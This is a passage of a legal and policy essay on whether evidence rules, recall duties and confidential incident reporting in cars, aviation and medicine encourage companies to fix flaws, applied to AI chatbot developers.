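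States write their own rules of evidence. California has kept the words that Mosk interpreted, as printed in Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence* (2022), so a plaintiff with a strict liability claim in a California state court can still use a fix to prove a defect. Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, and some of the suits over their chatbots are there too. Hawaii's rule, Rubin noted, explicitly lists "proving dangerous defect in products liability cases" among the permitted uses of a fix. Alaska's rule had a similar clause when he wrote, and official comments on the Colorado and Wyoming rules adopted *Ault*.

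Ohio has changed sides in this dispute. In 1994 its Supreme Court considered a suit by a worker named Lester, who was injured while using a cutting press. Afterward, a company called Amtex put a guard on the machine, and the manufacturer redesigned similar presses. Justice Douglas, writing for six of the seven justices, held that the trial judge was wrong to keep evidence of both changes from the jury. He reasoned that any important evidence is prejudicial to somebody, and wrote, "Let the jury decide!" But the decision no longer governs, because in 2000 Ohio extended its rule against such evidence to cover product defects, as the federal rule does.

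The manufacturer argued that *Ault* applied only to mass producers. Douglas replied that strict liability applies to large and small manufacturers alike, and that he saw no good reason to treat them differently. That is a fair reading of the rule's wording, but Mosk's prediction about how a company would behave depended on it having many future customers to protect. A firm that builds a few presses a year doesn't have that many.

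Illinois had not settled the question by 2020. Mosk had cited a 1972 Illinois appeals court decision to support his view, but *Sufficiently in Conflict* (Wilcox, 2020) explains that later decisions conflicted and that the state left its own Rule 407 blank. According to Chao, many states, but not all, had extended the exclusion to product liability by 2019.

Whether a case is heard in state or federal court can matter as much as the state it comes from. When a federal court hears a state-law claim because the parties come from different states, it still applies the federal rules of evidence. The court did so in *Flaminio*, a Wisconsin case, even though Wisconsin's own Supreme Court had followed *Ault*. Two people hurt by the same chatbot in Los Angeles could therefore bring identical strict liability claims, one in state court and one in federal court, and only the plaintiff in state court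 could use the developer's new filter to prove a defect. A developer deciding whether to add the filter does not know where future plaintiffs will sue, so it has to assume that some jurors will hear about the change.

Even in California, jurors are supposed to ignore the fix when they consider negligence. Ault sued for both negligence and strict liability, as plaintiffs commonly do. A jury hearing both claims must consider the gear box fix as evidence when deciding strict liability but disregard it when deciding negligence.

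### When Mosk's arithmetic works

Mosk and Posner can both be right, depending on the numbers. Under the inequality from the first section, a fix pays when *c* + Δ*mL* is less than *npL*. Mosk assumed that *m*, the number of people already hurt, was one and that *n*, the number of injuries the fix would prevent, was large. Suppose the fix turns a certain win in court into a certain loss, so Δ is 1. If *p* is 0.2, a fix that costs nothing still pays if it prevents more than five injuries.

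Posner's case is also easy to construct. Suppose a company expects to sell another 20,000 units of a product that injures one user in every 100,000. A fix would prevent 0.2 injuries on average. If one injury in five leads to a paid claim of $2 million, the fix would save the company an average of $80,000. But if hearing about the fix makes the jury ten percentage points more likely to find for the one existing plaintiff, the company expects to lose $200,000. It would then leave the flaw alone even if the repair were free. A company that makes tens of thousands of units, and so meets Mosk's test, can still lose money by fixing a flaw if the fix would prevent too few injuries.

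Neither judge discussed another cost of making a fix, which comes from the old products still in use. When Harvester began fitting iron gear boxes, the Scouts already on the road kept their aluminium ones. Anyone hurt later in an old Scout could cite the change of metal as evidence, and Rule 407 would not exclude it, because the change came before the injury. An update to a hosted chatbot leaves no old copies in use. The invented figures below compare the two cases, again with *L* = $2 million, Δ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, and on the assumption that everyone hurt by an unfixed product sues if a fix is made.

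| | Carmaker changes future cars | Developer updates a hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt before the fix | 20 | 20 |
| People hurt later by old copies | 30 | 0 |
| Injuries the fix prevents | 20 | 50 |
| Claims the fix saves | $8 million | $20 million |
| Risk added if all jurors hear of the fix | $10 million | $4 million |
| Risk added if Rule 407 applies | $6 million | $0 |

The carmaker has a financial reason to make the change only if Rule 407 applies and the change costs less than $2 million. The chatbot developer should make the update whether or not the rule applies, unless the work is very expensive. Mosk's argument therefore applies better to a hosted AI system than it did to the Scout. A developer that lets people download its model is closer to the carmaker's position. A developer about to retire a model has few future injuries to prevent, so Posner's argument is stronger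 in that case.

The *Duke* note suggested that companies would be pressed to improve their products because a jury's finding that a product is defective may be admissible in later suits over similar products. The same point can work against Mosk, because it raises the stakes of the first trial. If a fix helps the first plaintiff win, and the verdict then helps the next 200, the company has risked much more than one case by making the fix.

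The argument also assumes that the company would pay for future injuries. Trout (2025) lists reasons it might not in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, a study of whether insurers could make AI developers more careful. A firm may run out of money or expect a government rescue, or it may assign its engineers to new features because it is competing for market share. Trout thinks these problems matter less for ordinary product accidents, where customers can punish an unsafe seller, than for catastrophes that harm people who never bought anything. Mosk's point about public image is also weaker for such catastrophes, because a company worries most about its image among potential customers.

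### What jurors do with a fix

The discussion so far has taken Δ as given. The best available evidence on it comes from the staircase and snowboard experiments by Chao and Santos. They recruited mock jurors online for a few dollars each, showed them about 15 minutes of argument and legal instructions, and added one element of the trial at a time. In the staircase case, one group saw only the basic dispute. A second group also heard the landlord argue that a safer staircase was not feasible, and a third also learned that he had later added a landing. Two more groups saw all of this and were instructed by the judge to consider the landing for one purpose and not another. For one of these two groups, the judge also explained that the law is meant to encourage people to fix problems.

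Evidence of the fix helped plaintiffs less in the snowboard case than in the staircase case, but the effect was statistically significant in both. In the staircase case, the instruction with a reason reduced the effect without eliminating it, while the plain instruction made no significant difference. In the snowboard case, the plain instruction appeared to do nothing, and the one with a reason seemed to weaken the effect, but not by enough to rule out chance. If judges admit evidence of fixes for limited purposes, they should at least tell jurors why the limit exists.

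The snowboard jurors who heard about the redesign awarded lower damages, as the first section described, and they found the snowboarder partly at fault more often, 46 per cent of the time rather than 31. According to Chao, the p-values for damages and shared fault were .076 and .11, so if hearing about the redesign had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 8 and 11 per cent of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. For net damages, which combine the two measures, the p-value was .04.

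The drop in net damages may be large. If the percentages are the average share of blame that jurors put on the snowboarder, deducting them from the average awards of $310,000 and $259,000 leaves about $214,000 without the redesign and $140,000 with it, a fall of about a third. For a plaintiff who started with an even chance of winning, the redesign would then have to raise that chance to 76 per cent to keep expected damages the same. On those figures, the manufacturer might prefer the jury to know about the redesign.

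A company should not rely on this result, because the net effect only just passed the usual threshold for significance, Chao and Santos examined several outcomes, and the staircase jurors showed no such drop. They also compared the expected value of the snowboard claim, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the award, and found no significant difference between any of the versions. A fix could therefore raise the manufacturer's expected payout, lower it or leave it unchanged. That finding is still a problem for the traditional theory, which assumes that a fix always makes a defendant worse off.

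### Hindsight without a repair

Jurors in every injury trial know that something went wrong, and this affects their judgment even if nobody mentions a repair. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski measured it in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) with 76 Stanford undergraduates. One group acted as city planners deciding whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch a drawbridge in winter, when ice or debris might block the river and cause a $1 million flood. The others acted as jurors after such a flood had damaged a bakery. All of them heard nearly the same evidence and had the same rule, that the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

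Only 24 per cent of the planners would have hired the operator, but 57 per cent of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so. The judge had warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but this made almost no difference (56 per cent against 58). The jurors were students who decided alone and had no instruction on the burden of proof, so the gap might be smaller with real juries.

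More recent evidence on warnings is slightly more encouraging. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* reports a 2022 study by Conklin in which a prompt given before the evidence significantly reduced hindsight bias. Timing cannot fully explain why Kamin and Rachlinski found no such effect, since they also gave an instruction at the start, but they had only about 25 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

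In *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule*, Eberwine (2005) applies this research to repairs. She argues that jurors let a later repair shape their view of what the defendant should have known, and so overestimate how obvious the repair was beforehand. She also describes studies of therapists whose patients later hurt someone. People who knew about the violence were more likely to call the therapist negligent, even when the therapist had met professional standards. An AI company accused of failing to act on a user's threats would face much the same problem, whether or not it later changed its system.

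Rule 407 cannot remove that part of the bias, because it does not hide the accident. At most, it can remove any bias that knowing about the repair adds. Chao's experiments are more useful than the flood study for estimating that added bias, because all of his jurors knew about the injury and only some knew about the repair.

Evidence of a later repair can sway judges as well as juries. In June 2026 a Connecticut appeals court ordered a new trial in a suit against a landlord over a fall on some stairs, because the trial judge, sitting without a jury, had expressly relied on photographs of the repaired stairs in finding the landlord negligent (Insurance Journal, *Landlord Harmed by Before/After Repair Photos Wins New Trial Over Negligence Claim*, 2026). *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information*, by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, reports experiments in which judges struggled to disregard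 information they were not supposed to consider. A developer that chooses a trial without a jury may therefore gain less than it hopes.

Some scholars doubt that laboratory findings of this kind justify changing the law. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticized two researchers who had used hindsight bias to argue that juries are bad at setting punitive damages. In the paper's full title, he calls their work a failed "social science case for change". The Connecticut ruling is only one case, but it shows the effect outside a laboratory, in a judge's stated reasons.

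### What companies do

Evidence about jurors cannot settle whether companies leave flaws unfixed, because that requires observing companies. Mosk did not observe any, and Rubin admitted that he had no evidence. *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a law school exercise based on Ault's accident and published by Harvard with a 2024 copyright date, concludes in its commentary that neither side "in this debate can offer data" on whether the rule affects what mass producers do. Nobody has measured the effect that the advisory committee gave as its main reason for Rule 407.

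Rubin kept the rule because nobody had disproved its premise. The Harvard commentary suggests dropping it for lack of proof and applying the ordinary tests of relevance, which would usually let the jury hear about the fix. Dropping the rule seems the stronger position to the extent that the rule rests on incentives alone, because excluding useful evidence definitely harms injured people's cases. But Chao's results give some support to the separate argument that jurors make too much of a fix, and that argument does not depend on how companies behave.

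Comparing repairs in states that admit evidence of fixes with repairs in states that exclude it would work badly for mass producers, because the laws of all those states can influence the same design. Harvester sold the same Scout across the country, and a chatbot developer usually gives users in California and Texas the same model. Landlords would be easier to study, since a staircase stays in one state, but Mosk already accepted that the rule might influence them. A study of manufacturers might instead measure how quickly firms changed designs before and after a state switched rules, as Ohio did in 2000, and concentrate on firms that sell mostly within that state.

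Researchers could also ask companies whether they know the rule. It can encourage a repair only if the person deciding on the repair, or that person's lawyer, has heard of it and trusts it. Neither Mosk nor Rubin cited a survey on this. Clark's footnote suggests that even a well-informed manager would hesitate to rely on the rule because its exceptions are hard to predict. An engineer who rewrites a system prompt to stop a chatbot encouraging violence may never speak to a lawyer, in which case the law of evidence has no effect on the decision.

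There is more research on the wider question of whether liability makes products safer, though still not much. Polinsky and Shavell, in the article quoted earlier on strict liability, reviewed statistical studies of private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. Those studies did not show that product liability had reduced accidents. They argued that for widely sold products, regulators and the fear of losing customers may already give manufacturers most of their incentive to make products safe. Goldberg and Zipursky wrote a reply defending product liability. The finding is a problem for both sides in the dispute over fixes. If lawsuits have little influence on manufacturers, the threat of future suits will not push them to repair a flaw, as Mosk believed it would, but the fear of helping a past plaintiff should not deter them either.

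Three products are a small sample, and chatbots differ from all of them. Federal agencies approve vaccines and certify aircraft before anyone can sell them, while a developer can release a new model with far less outside scrutiny. Because chatbots face less regulation, liability might matter more for them.

Admitting evidence of fixes could also influence a company before anybody is hurt. If jurors will hear about every later improvement, the company can expect to lose more lawsuits after an accident, so it has more reason to look for flaws before release. The *Duke* note made this argument in 1972, and hindsight bias should have a similar effect. Kamin and Rachlinski predicted that companies facing biased juries would spend more on precautions than the risks justified. This pressure would encourage an AI developer to test for another month rather than launch early, even if the same evidence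 rule later made it slower to correct flaws the tests had missed.

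## Compulsory recalls and protected reports in cars, aviation and medicine

Rule 407 removes one reason for leaving a hazard alone, but it does not require anyone to fix the hazard. In some industries, Congress went further by requiring companies to make repairs or by protecting people who report what went wrong.

### The duty to recall

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required carmakers to tell owners about safety defects, and in 1974 Congress also required them to fix those defects free of charge. Carmakers must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within five working days of deciding that it exists. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall. The remedy may be a software change, as in Tesla's 2023 recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

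Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers most household goods. A company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission's regulations require the report within 24 hours, but allow a short investigation first if the facts are unclear. The company may deny in its report that the product is defective, and the Commission generally cannot publish the report until the two sides agree on a remedy or the Commission brings a case. These terms make reporting early less of an admission of fault.

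A large enough penalty for delay can make fixing a flaw less expensive than leaving it alone. In the first section's invented case of a flaw found late, making the fix left the developer $38 million worse off, even though the fix itself cost nothing. In 2015 Congress raised the maximum penalty for a carmaker's related violations to $105 million, and NHTSA has since adjusted it for inflation. A company facing a $105 million penalty would expect to lose less by making the fix if NHTSA had a better than 36 per cent chance of discovering the delay (38 ÷ 105). The Commission's maximum of about $17 million would be too small to outweigh the $38 million loss even if the Commission discovered every delay. However, executives can also be prosecuted. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two Gree USA executives of failing to report a defect that made dehumidifiers sold by the company catch fire.

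In 2014, General Motors (GM) paid a $35 million penalty, then the maximum, for reporting a faulty ignition switch late. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. A GM engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without giving it a new part number, which made the change hard to detect. Buyers of newer cars got the better switch, but owners of older ones received no recall notice until 2014, and GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Recall laws therefore have to require notice as well as repair. An unannounced update to a hosted chatbot would at least protect every current user, but people harmed by the old version might never learn why.

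### Recalls in front of a jury

A recall forced on a company can still help the people suing it. In January 1982, Charles and Betty Jo Chase were driving their 1980 Chevrolet Citation when an oncoming car slid across the icy road. Charles braked, the Citation turned to the left, and Betty Jo suffered brain damage in the collision. The couple blamed the brakes. GM had changed the rear brake linings on new Citations in July 1980, three months after the Chases bought theirs. In February 1983, after complaints about locking brakes and pressure from NHTSA, GM recalled the older cars to make the same change.

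In *Chase v. General Motors Corporation*, the trial judge excluded the recall letter because the government had required it, but he allowed testimony that the recall had happened. The Chases' lawyer then told the jury that GM had recalled the cars "voluntarily", and asked why it would spend ten million dollars if the brakes were sound. The jury awarded the couple about $2.26 million. In 1988 the Fourth Circuit threw out the verdict, partly because of misleading videos of brake tests and partly because Rule 407 barred the evidence of the recall.

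Rule 407 exists to encourage repairs, and the opinion did not address the obvious objection that a company needs no encouragement to make a repair it is required to make. The Tenth Circuit accepted this argument in 1983, in a case about a plane crash, and the Eighth Circuit accepted it in 1990. On that view, jurors may hear about a fix that a regulator ordered, but not about the same fix made voluntarily.

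Most recalls begin with a company's own decision that a defect exists, often after negotiation with the regulator, so the company usually has some choice, contrary to the objection. If jurors will hear about the recall, the company has a reason to dispute the defect or to recall fewer cars. Resistance can succeed, as it did for GM when the government sued in 1983 to force a wider recall of the Citation and related models, and lost. A compelled fix is also weaker evidence of what the company believed, which may be why the trial judge in *Chase* treated compulsion as a reason to exclude the letter. Admitting only compelled fixes would therefore let in the weakest evidence of the company's beliefs, and jurors might still give it great weight because a government agency was behind the fixes.

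Courts have both admitted and excluded recall notices as evidence. A review by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) cites a 1977 Eighth Circuit decision that treated a manufacturer's recall letter as an admissible statement by the company. According to the Harvard Wiki commentary, the same court in 1992 upheld the use of evidence about a recalled walking cane. Both decisions came before the 1997 amendment extended Rule 407 to product defects. In 2010, according to a defence-side survey on JD Supra, the Fifth Circuit excluded two Harley-Davidson recall notices, reasoning that the injured rider might have avoided her accident if she had received them earlier and taken the motorcycle to a dealer.

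The Chases could still use the July 1980 change at their new trial, because GM had made it before their accident. Plaintiffs' lawyers today can also read a carmaker's defect report to NHTSA, because the agency publishes it. The report must include a chronology of the events that led the company to identify the defect.

The legal duty gives car companies a reason to fix a defect whether or not Rule 407 protects them. No American safety agency has a similar general power to order chatbot recalls, and the new AI incident laws mostly require companies to report problems rather than fix them.

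### Crash reports and pilots' mistakes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and determines their probable cause. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but it sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can order the changes. Since the 1930s Congress has kept official crash reports out of damages suits. Under the current U.S. Code, neither side can use any part of the Board's report on the accident.

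Defendants have good reason to want this protection, since jurors would probably find it hard to ignore an official conclusion about the cause. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the plaintiffs planned to use the Board's report to support claims for injuries and punitive damages. According to the trial court's opinion in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), United and the engine maker, General Electric, invoked the ban to keep out the whole report.

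Lawyers still argue over whether the facts in these reports are admissible. CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court* says that courts admit the factual portions at most. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a stricter ruling, in which a federal court in Washington State excluded a report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it. The Board's regulations reduce the problem by separating its own report, which contains the conclusions, from its investigators' factual reports, which the ban does not cover. A plaintiff can therefore use the measurements from the wreckage but has to hire an expert to explain them.

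The ban may also make companies more willing to help. According to *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, written for the pilots' association AOPA, aircraft and engine manufacturers get access to investigations and regularly comment on the final report. They would presumably comment less freely if a jury might later read the report. But the arrangement favours companies over the people likely to sue them. Pilots and their families rarely take part, and often can't see the evidence until the Board has finished.

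Aviation also collects reports of near misses, so that hazards can be found before they cause a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme that promised limited immunity to people who reported mistakes, but they still had to report to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports under what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details and has no power to punish anyone in aviation. The change suggests that a promise of immunity was not enough while the regulator itself received the reports.

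Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can all file reports. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the agency learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension as long as the person:

- reported to NASA within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- had no other violation on record from the previous five years.

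The protection is for individuals, and it does not cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a person is unfit for the job. It also gives nobody immunity from private lawsuits, so an airline that reported its own dangerous practice would not avoid paying damages to injured passengers.

### Confidential reports in hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 applied some of these ideas to medicine. Hospitals can send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies them for lessons. Under the Act, plaintiffs cannot obtain this material in discovery or use it at trial. A judge can release it for a criminal case, but only after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith.

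This protection covers the investigation, which Rule 407 often does not. If a hospital prepares an analysis of a fatal overdose for a patient safety organization and submits it, the family's lawyer cannot obtain the analysis. The lawyer can still get the medical chart, because the privilege excludes original records, even if the hospital sends copies to the organization. AI developers have no equivalent scheme and must rely on the ordinary privileges for company investigations.

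The Act has not achieved much nationally. In 2018, 25 per cent of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered some harm from their care, compared with 27 per cent in 2008. These figures come from HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general. It also found that only 3 to 13 patient safety organizations a year sent data to the national database between 2010 and 2022, although 108 existed in 2023. Some hospitals hesitated to share data because they were unsure the legal protections would hold. The scheme may have helped individual hospitals more than the country as a whole. In 2019 the inspector general reported that more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable.

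Hospitals also failed to record 49 per cent of harmful events in their own systems. When the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general (HHS OIG) asked why, staff said in 46 per cent of these cases that they had not recognized the event as reportable harm, according to OR Manager (2025). In another 20 per cent, they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying illness. Staff might not admit to a fear of lawsuits, but these answers suggest that confidentiality addresses only part of the problem. Compulsory reporting does not solve the rest, since HHS OIG found in a related report that hospitals reported far fewer events than the states and Medicare's administrators expected.

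### Apologies without payment

Doctors have long worried that saying sorry to an injured patient would help the patient sue. In 1986 Massachusetts passed the first law against using such apologies in court, and by 2026, 39 states, the District of Columbia and Guam had such rules, according to KevinMD's *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (2026). Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not explanations of what went wrong. Connecticut's also covers statements of fault.

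Apology laws resemble Rule 407, since both exclude from evidence something a defendant does after an injury, in order to encourage it. They are easier to study because states adopted them at different times and a doctor usually practises in one state. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) used a national insurer's records to follow claims against 90 per cent of the country's physicians in one specialty for eight years. Among doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws made no substantial difference to the number of claims or the average payment.

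The results for the other doctors went against the purpose of the laws. The number of claims stayed about the same, but each claim was 46 per cent more likely to become a lawsuit, and payments more than doubled, according to a Vanderbilt University press release on Newswise. The researchers attribute this to patients often being unable to tell bad luck from a missed diagnosis until a doctor apologizes. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient has still heard it and can look for other evidence. An apology reveals less to a surgical patient with a sponge left inside, who already knows that something went wrong.

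These estimates may be imprecise because only about 360 of the specialty's roughly 9,000 doctors (about 4 per cent) faced a claim, and the researchers then divided that group into surgeons and others. The researchers also could not observe whether doctors apologized more often.

*Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011), an earlier study, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared changes in states that adopted apology laws with those in states that had not yet done so. In cases with the most severe injuries, the laws were associated with settlements that came 19 to 20 per cent faster and payments that were $58,000 to $73,000 lower. But the study's federal database contained only claims that ended in a payment. Many states had also passed their laws only a few years before the data ended in 2009, so slow cases, which may also be the expensive ones, could be missing. The later study is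 better evidence on whether patients sue, at least in the one specialty it covered, because the insurer's records included claims that ended without payment.

Neither study measured whether care became safer. McMichael (2019) came closer in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, which examined more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011 for a fall in defensive medicine, the treatment doctors give mainly to avoid being sued. Apology laws did not reduce the intensity of treatment, and patients stayed in hospital longer. He also found some evidence of a higher risk of death, which needs confirmation because it is hard to see how an apology law would cause it. Nothing in the study suggests that the laws made patients safer.

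If the insurer's records are a good guide, apologies alerted patients much as the Baycol recall did. A developer could likewise alert its users by announcing that an update gave dangerous medical answers.

### Disclosure with an offer

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues compared its claims before and after the change in *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010), using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years. The monthly rates of total liability spending and of payments to patients both fell by 59 per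 cent.

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan late in the period. The hospital also employed its own doctors and had its own insurer, so one institution could decide to admit an error and pay for it. Elsewhere, a hospital and an independent surgeon may have separate insurers who each want to blame the other.

A later Massachusetts study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), did include a comparison group. It compared trends at four hospitals that adopted such a programme with trends at similar hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures did not change significantly, and liability did not worsen at any of them. These results are much less impressive than Michigan's, but they are enough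 to counter the fear that honesty about errors will ruin a hospital.

Most patients at these hospitals received an explanation but no money. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems*, found that 91 per cent of events did not meet the criteria for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000, and only 5 per cent of events led to a claim or lawsuit. Like the apology laws, these programmes alert patients to possible errors. Their results probably differ because the hospitals also investigate each case and offer payment where they were at fault.

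Lower legal costs do not prove that hospitals fixed more hazards. Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* reports that experts still wanted evidence of a direct link between these programmes and safety. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that an investigation uncovers more when nobody is preparing for a trial. In their invented example, a hospital first blames its counting procedure for a sponge left in a patient, then learns from further interviews that the surgeon bullied nurses out of repeating the count. A hospital that had quietly settled the claim might never have learned this. The argument is plausible, but a fictional example cannot confirm it, and Boothman helped to run the Michigan programme.

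Some governments now push hospitals towards disclosure. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) explain in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that Medicare requires hospitals to state whether they have a disclosure programme, and that the United Kingdom and the Australian state of Victoria have made candour a legal duty. They warn that a mandate can lead hospitals to set up programmes mainly to meet the requirement.

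### What is missing for AI

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that companies largely check the safety of their own powerful models or hire evaluators to do it. After a death linked to a chatbot, the most detailed accounts usually come from the developer and the family's lawyers, who are on opposite sides of a lawsuit. If Congress barred developers' own incident reports from court but did not create an independent investigator, it would deprive injured people of evidence without giving the public anything in return.

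The bargain with pilots would also be hard to copy for AI engineers. An engineer who releases a dangerous update has no professional licence to suspend, so a regulator has no punishment to waive. Engineers are more likely to fear their employer, so the Patient Safety Act's ban on retaliation would be more useful, especially if engineers could report to a body outside the company.

Any reporting scheme depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a plane crash is easier to notice than harm caused by a conversation. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, the result can look like the natural course of the user's illness. Hospital staff struggle to tell harm from the course of an illness even when the patient is in front of them. A developer can read the conversation but often doesn't know what the user did next.

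Michigan's approach may be easier to adapt. Like the university's health system, the developer of a hosted chatbot controls the service and its records, and can decide for itself to admit a mistake. But it would face far more potential claimants than a hospital, many with injuries it could not verify. It could start with a small group, such as people who suffered a documented injury after using a faulty version that was live for a few days, because it could use its own logs to identify them and check what the chatbot had told them.

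## Investigations and test records that can be used in court

A developer that searches its logs for people its chatbot has harmed creates evidence that their lawyers can use. Rule 407 protects the later fix, but generally not the search results, tests and emails that led to it. These records can help a plaintiff more than the fix would, because they may show that the company knew of the flaw in time to act.

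Congress has closed this gap for official air-crash reports and some hospital reviews. Other companies have had to ask judges to close it.

### A privilege for self-criticism

After Frank Bredice died in a Washington hospital in December 1966, the plaintiff in the malpractice suit that followed asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his death. Judge Corcoran refused the request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), reasoning that doctors could not criticize one another constructively in "an atmosphere of apprehension" about lawsuits. He gave the minutes a qualified privilege, which a plaintiff could overcome only in extraordinary circumstances. Lawyers came to call it the self-critical analysis privilege. Corcoran predicted that the meetings would stop without the privilege. That seems too strong, because hospitals had to hold them to keep their accreditation, and the doctors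 would more likely have kept meeting but said less.

A 1994 federal ruling, reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), compared the self-critical analysis privilege to Rule 407. Without the privilege, a company can either investigate and correct a danger, creating a record that incriminates it, or deliberately avoid making a record and perhaps leave the public exposed. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* lists four conditions usually set by courts that accept the privilege. The company must have examined its own conduct critically, the public must have a strong interest in such information, disclosure must be likely to reduce the supply of that information, and the company must have kept the document confidential.

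The third condition is a prediction about behaviour, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did not believe it in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate on a Hawaiian cruise ship, hurt his back in a fall that he blamed on oil from a leaking mooring device. The company gave him excerpts that mentioned the leak from the minutes of four safety committee meetings, and withheld the rest as privileged self-critical analysis. Dowling lost at trial, but the appeals court ordered a new trial and held that the privilege does not protect routine safety reviews carried out before an accident.

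Judge Hall reasoned that companies would rarely give up such reviews, because they help companies avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. She pointed out that carmakers still reviewed the safety of their cars after an internal memorandum had exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages in 1981. This supports her view that companies would keep looking for hazards, but it doesn't show that their engineers still wrote as frankly about what they found. Hall also thought the minutes would be invaluable to plaintiffs, because they could show whether the company had considered the leak dangerous, whom it had told to make the repair, and whether it usually let hazards persist.

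She thought investigations after an accident were different. She agreed with a 1987 decision that protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report, because a company that expects a lawsuit has more reason to hold back. Rule 407 makes a similar distinction, since it covers only measures taken after an injury. Many courts do not recognize the privilege even for investigations after an accident, so a company cannot rely on it.

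The distinction is also hard to apply to a chatbot with millions of daily users. Suppose ten users complain of dangerous medical advice, the developer runs tests to find out why, and the same flaw injures an eleventh user a week later. The tests are a post-accident investigation in the first ten cases and a pre-accident review in the eleventh. A court that followed Hall's reasoning might let only the eleventh user have the results.

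### Investigations run through lawyers

Companies have had more success with two older protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it can extend to experts a lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company that withholds an expert's analysis of its server logs may still have to hand over the logs.

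After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the law firm then signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and the bank argued that it was work product.

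In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), Judge Trenga ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach. He accepted that the bank expected lawsuits when Mandiant started work. But the bank also had to show that it would not have obtained essentially the same report otherwise, and it could not. Mandiant had been on retainer since 2015 to provide the same services, and the bank had first paid for those services as a "business critical" expense. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant had received the report.

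The more a company's engineers need a report, the less likely this test is to protect it, because the company would probably have commissioned it anyway. Capital One made a similar argument, warning that companies would stop keeping investigators on retainer or would hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. Trenga replied in a footnote that companies could use separate contracts or separate teams, but these would take time and money that could have gone into repairs.

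Other courts later ruled similarly. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a post on the website DataBreaches.Net, summarizes advice from two lawyers at the firm Greenberg Traurig. The lawyers cite three such rulings, from 2021 and 2023, and tell companies to assume that their communications with forensic investigators will not be privileged.

### What breach lawyers told researchers

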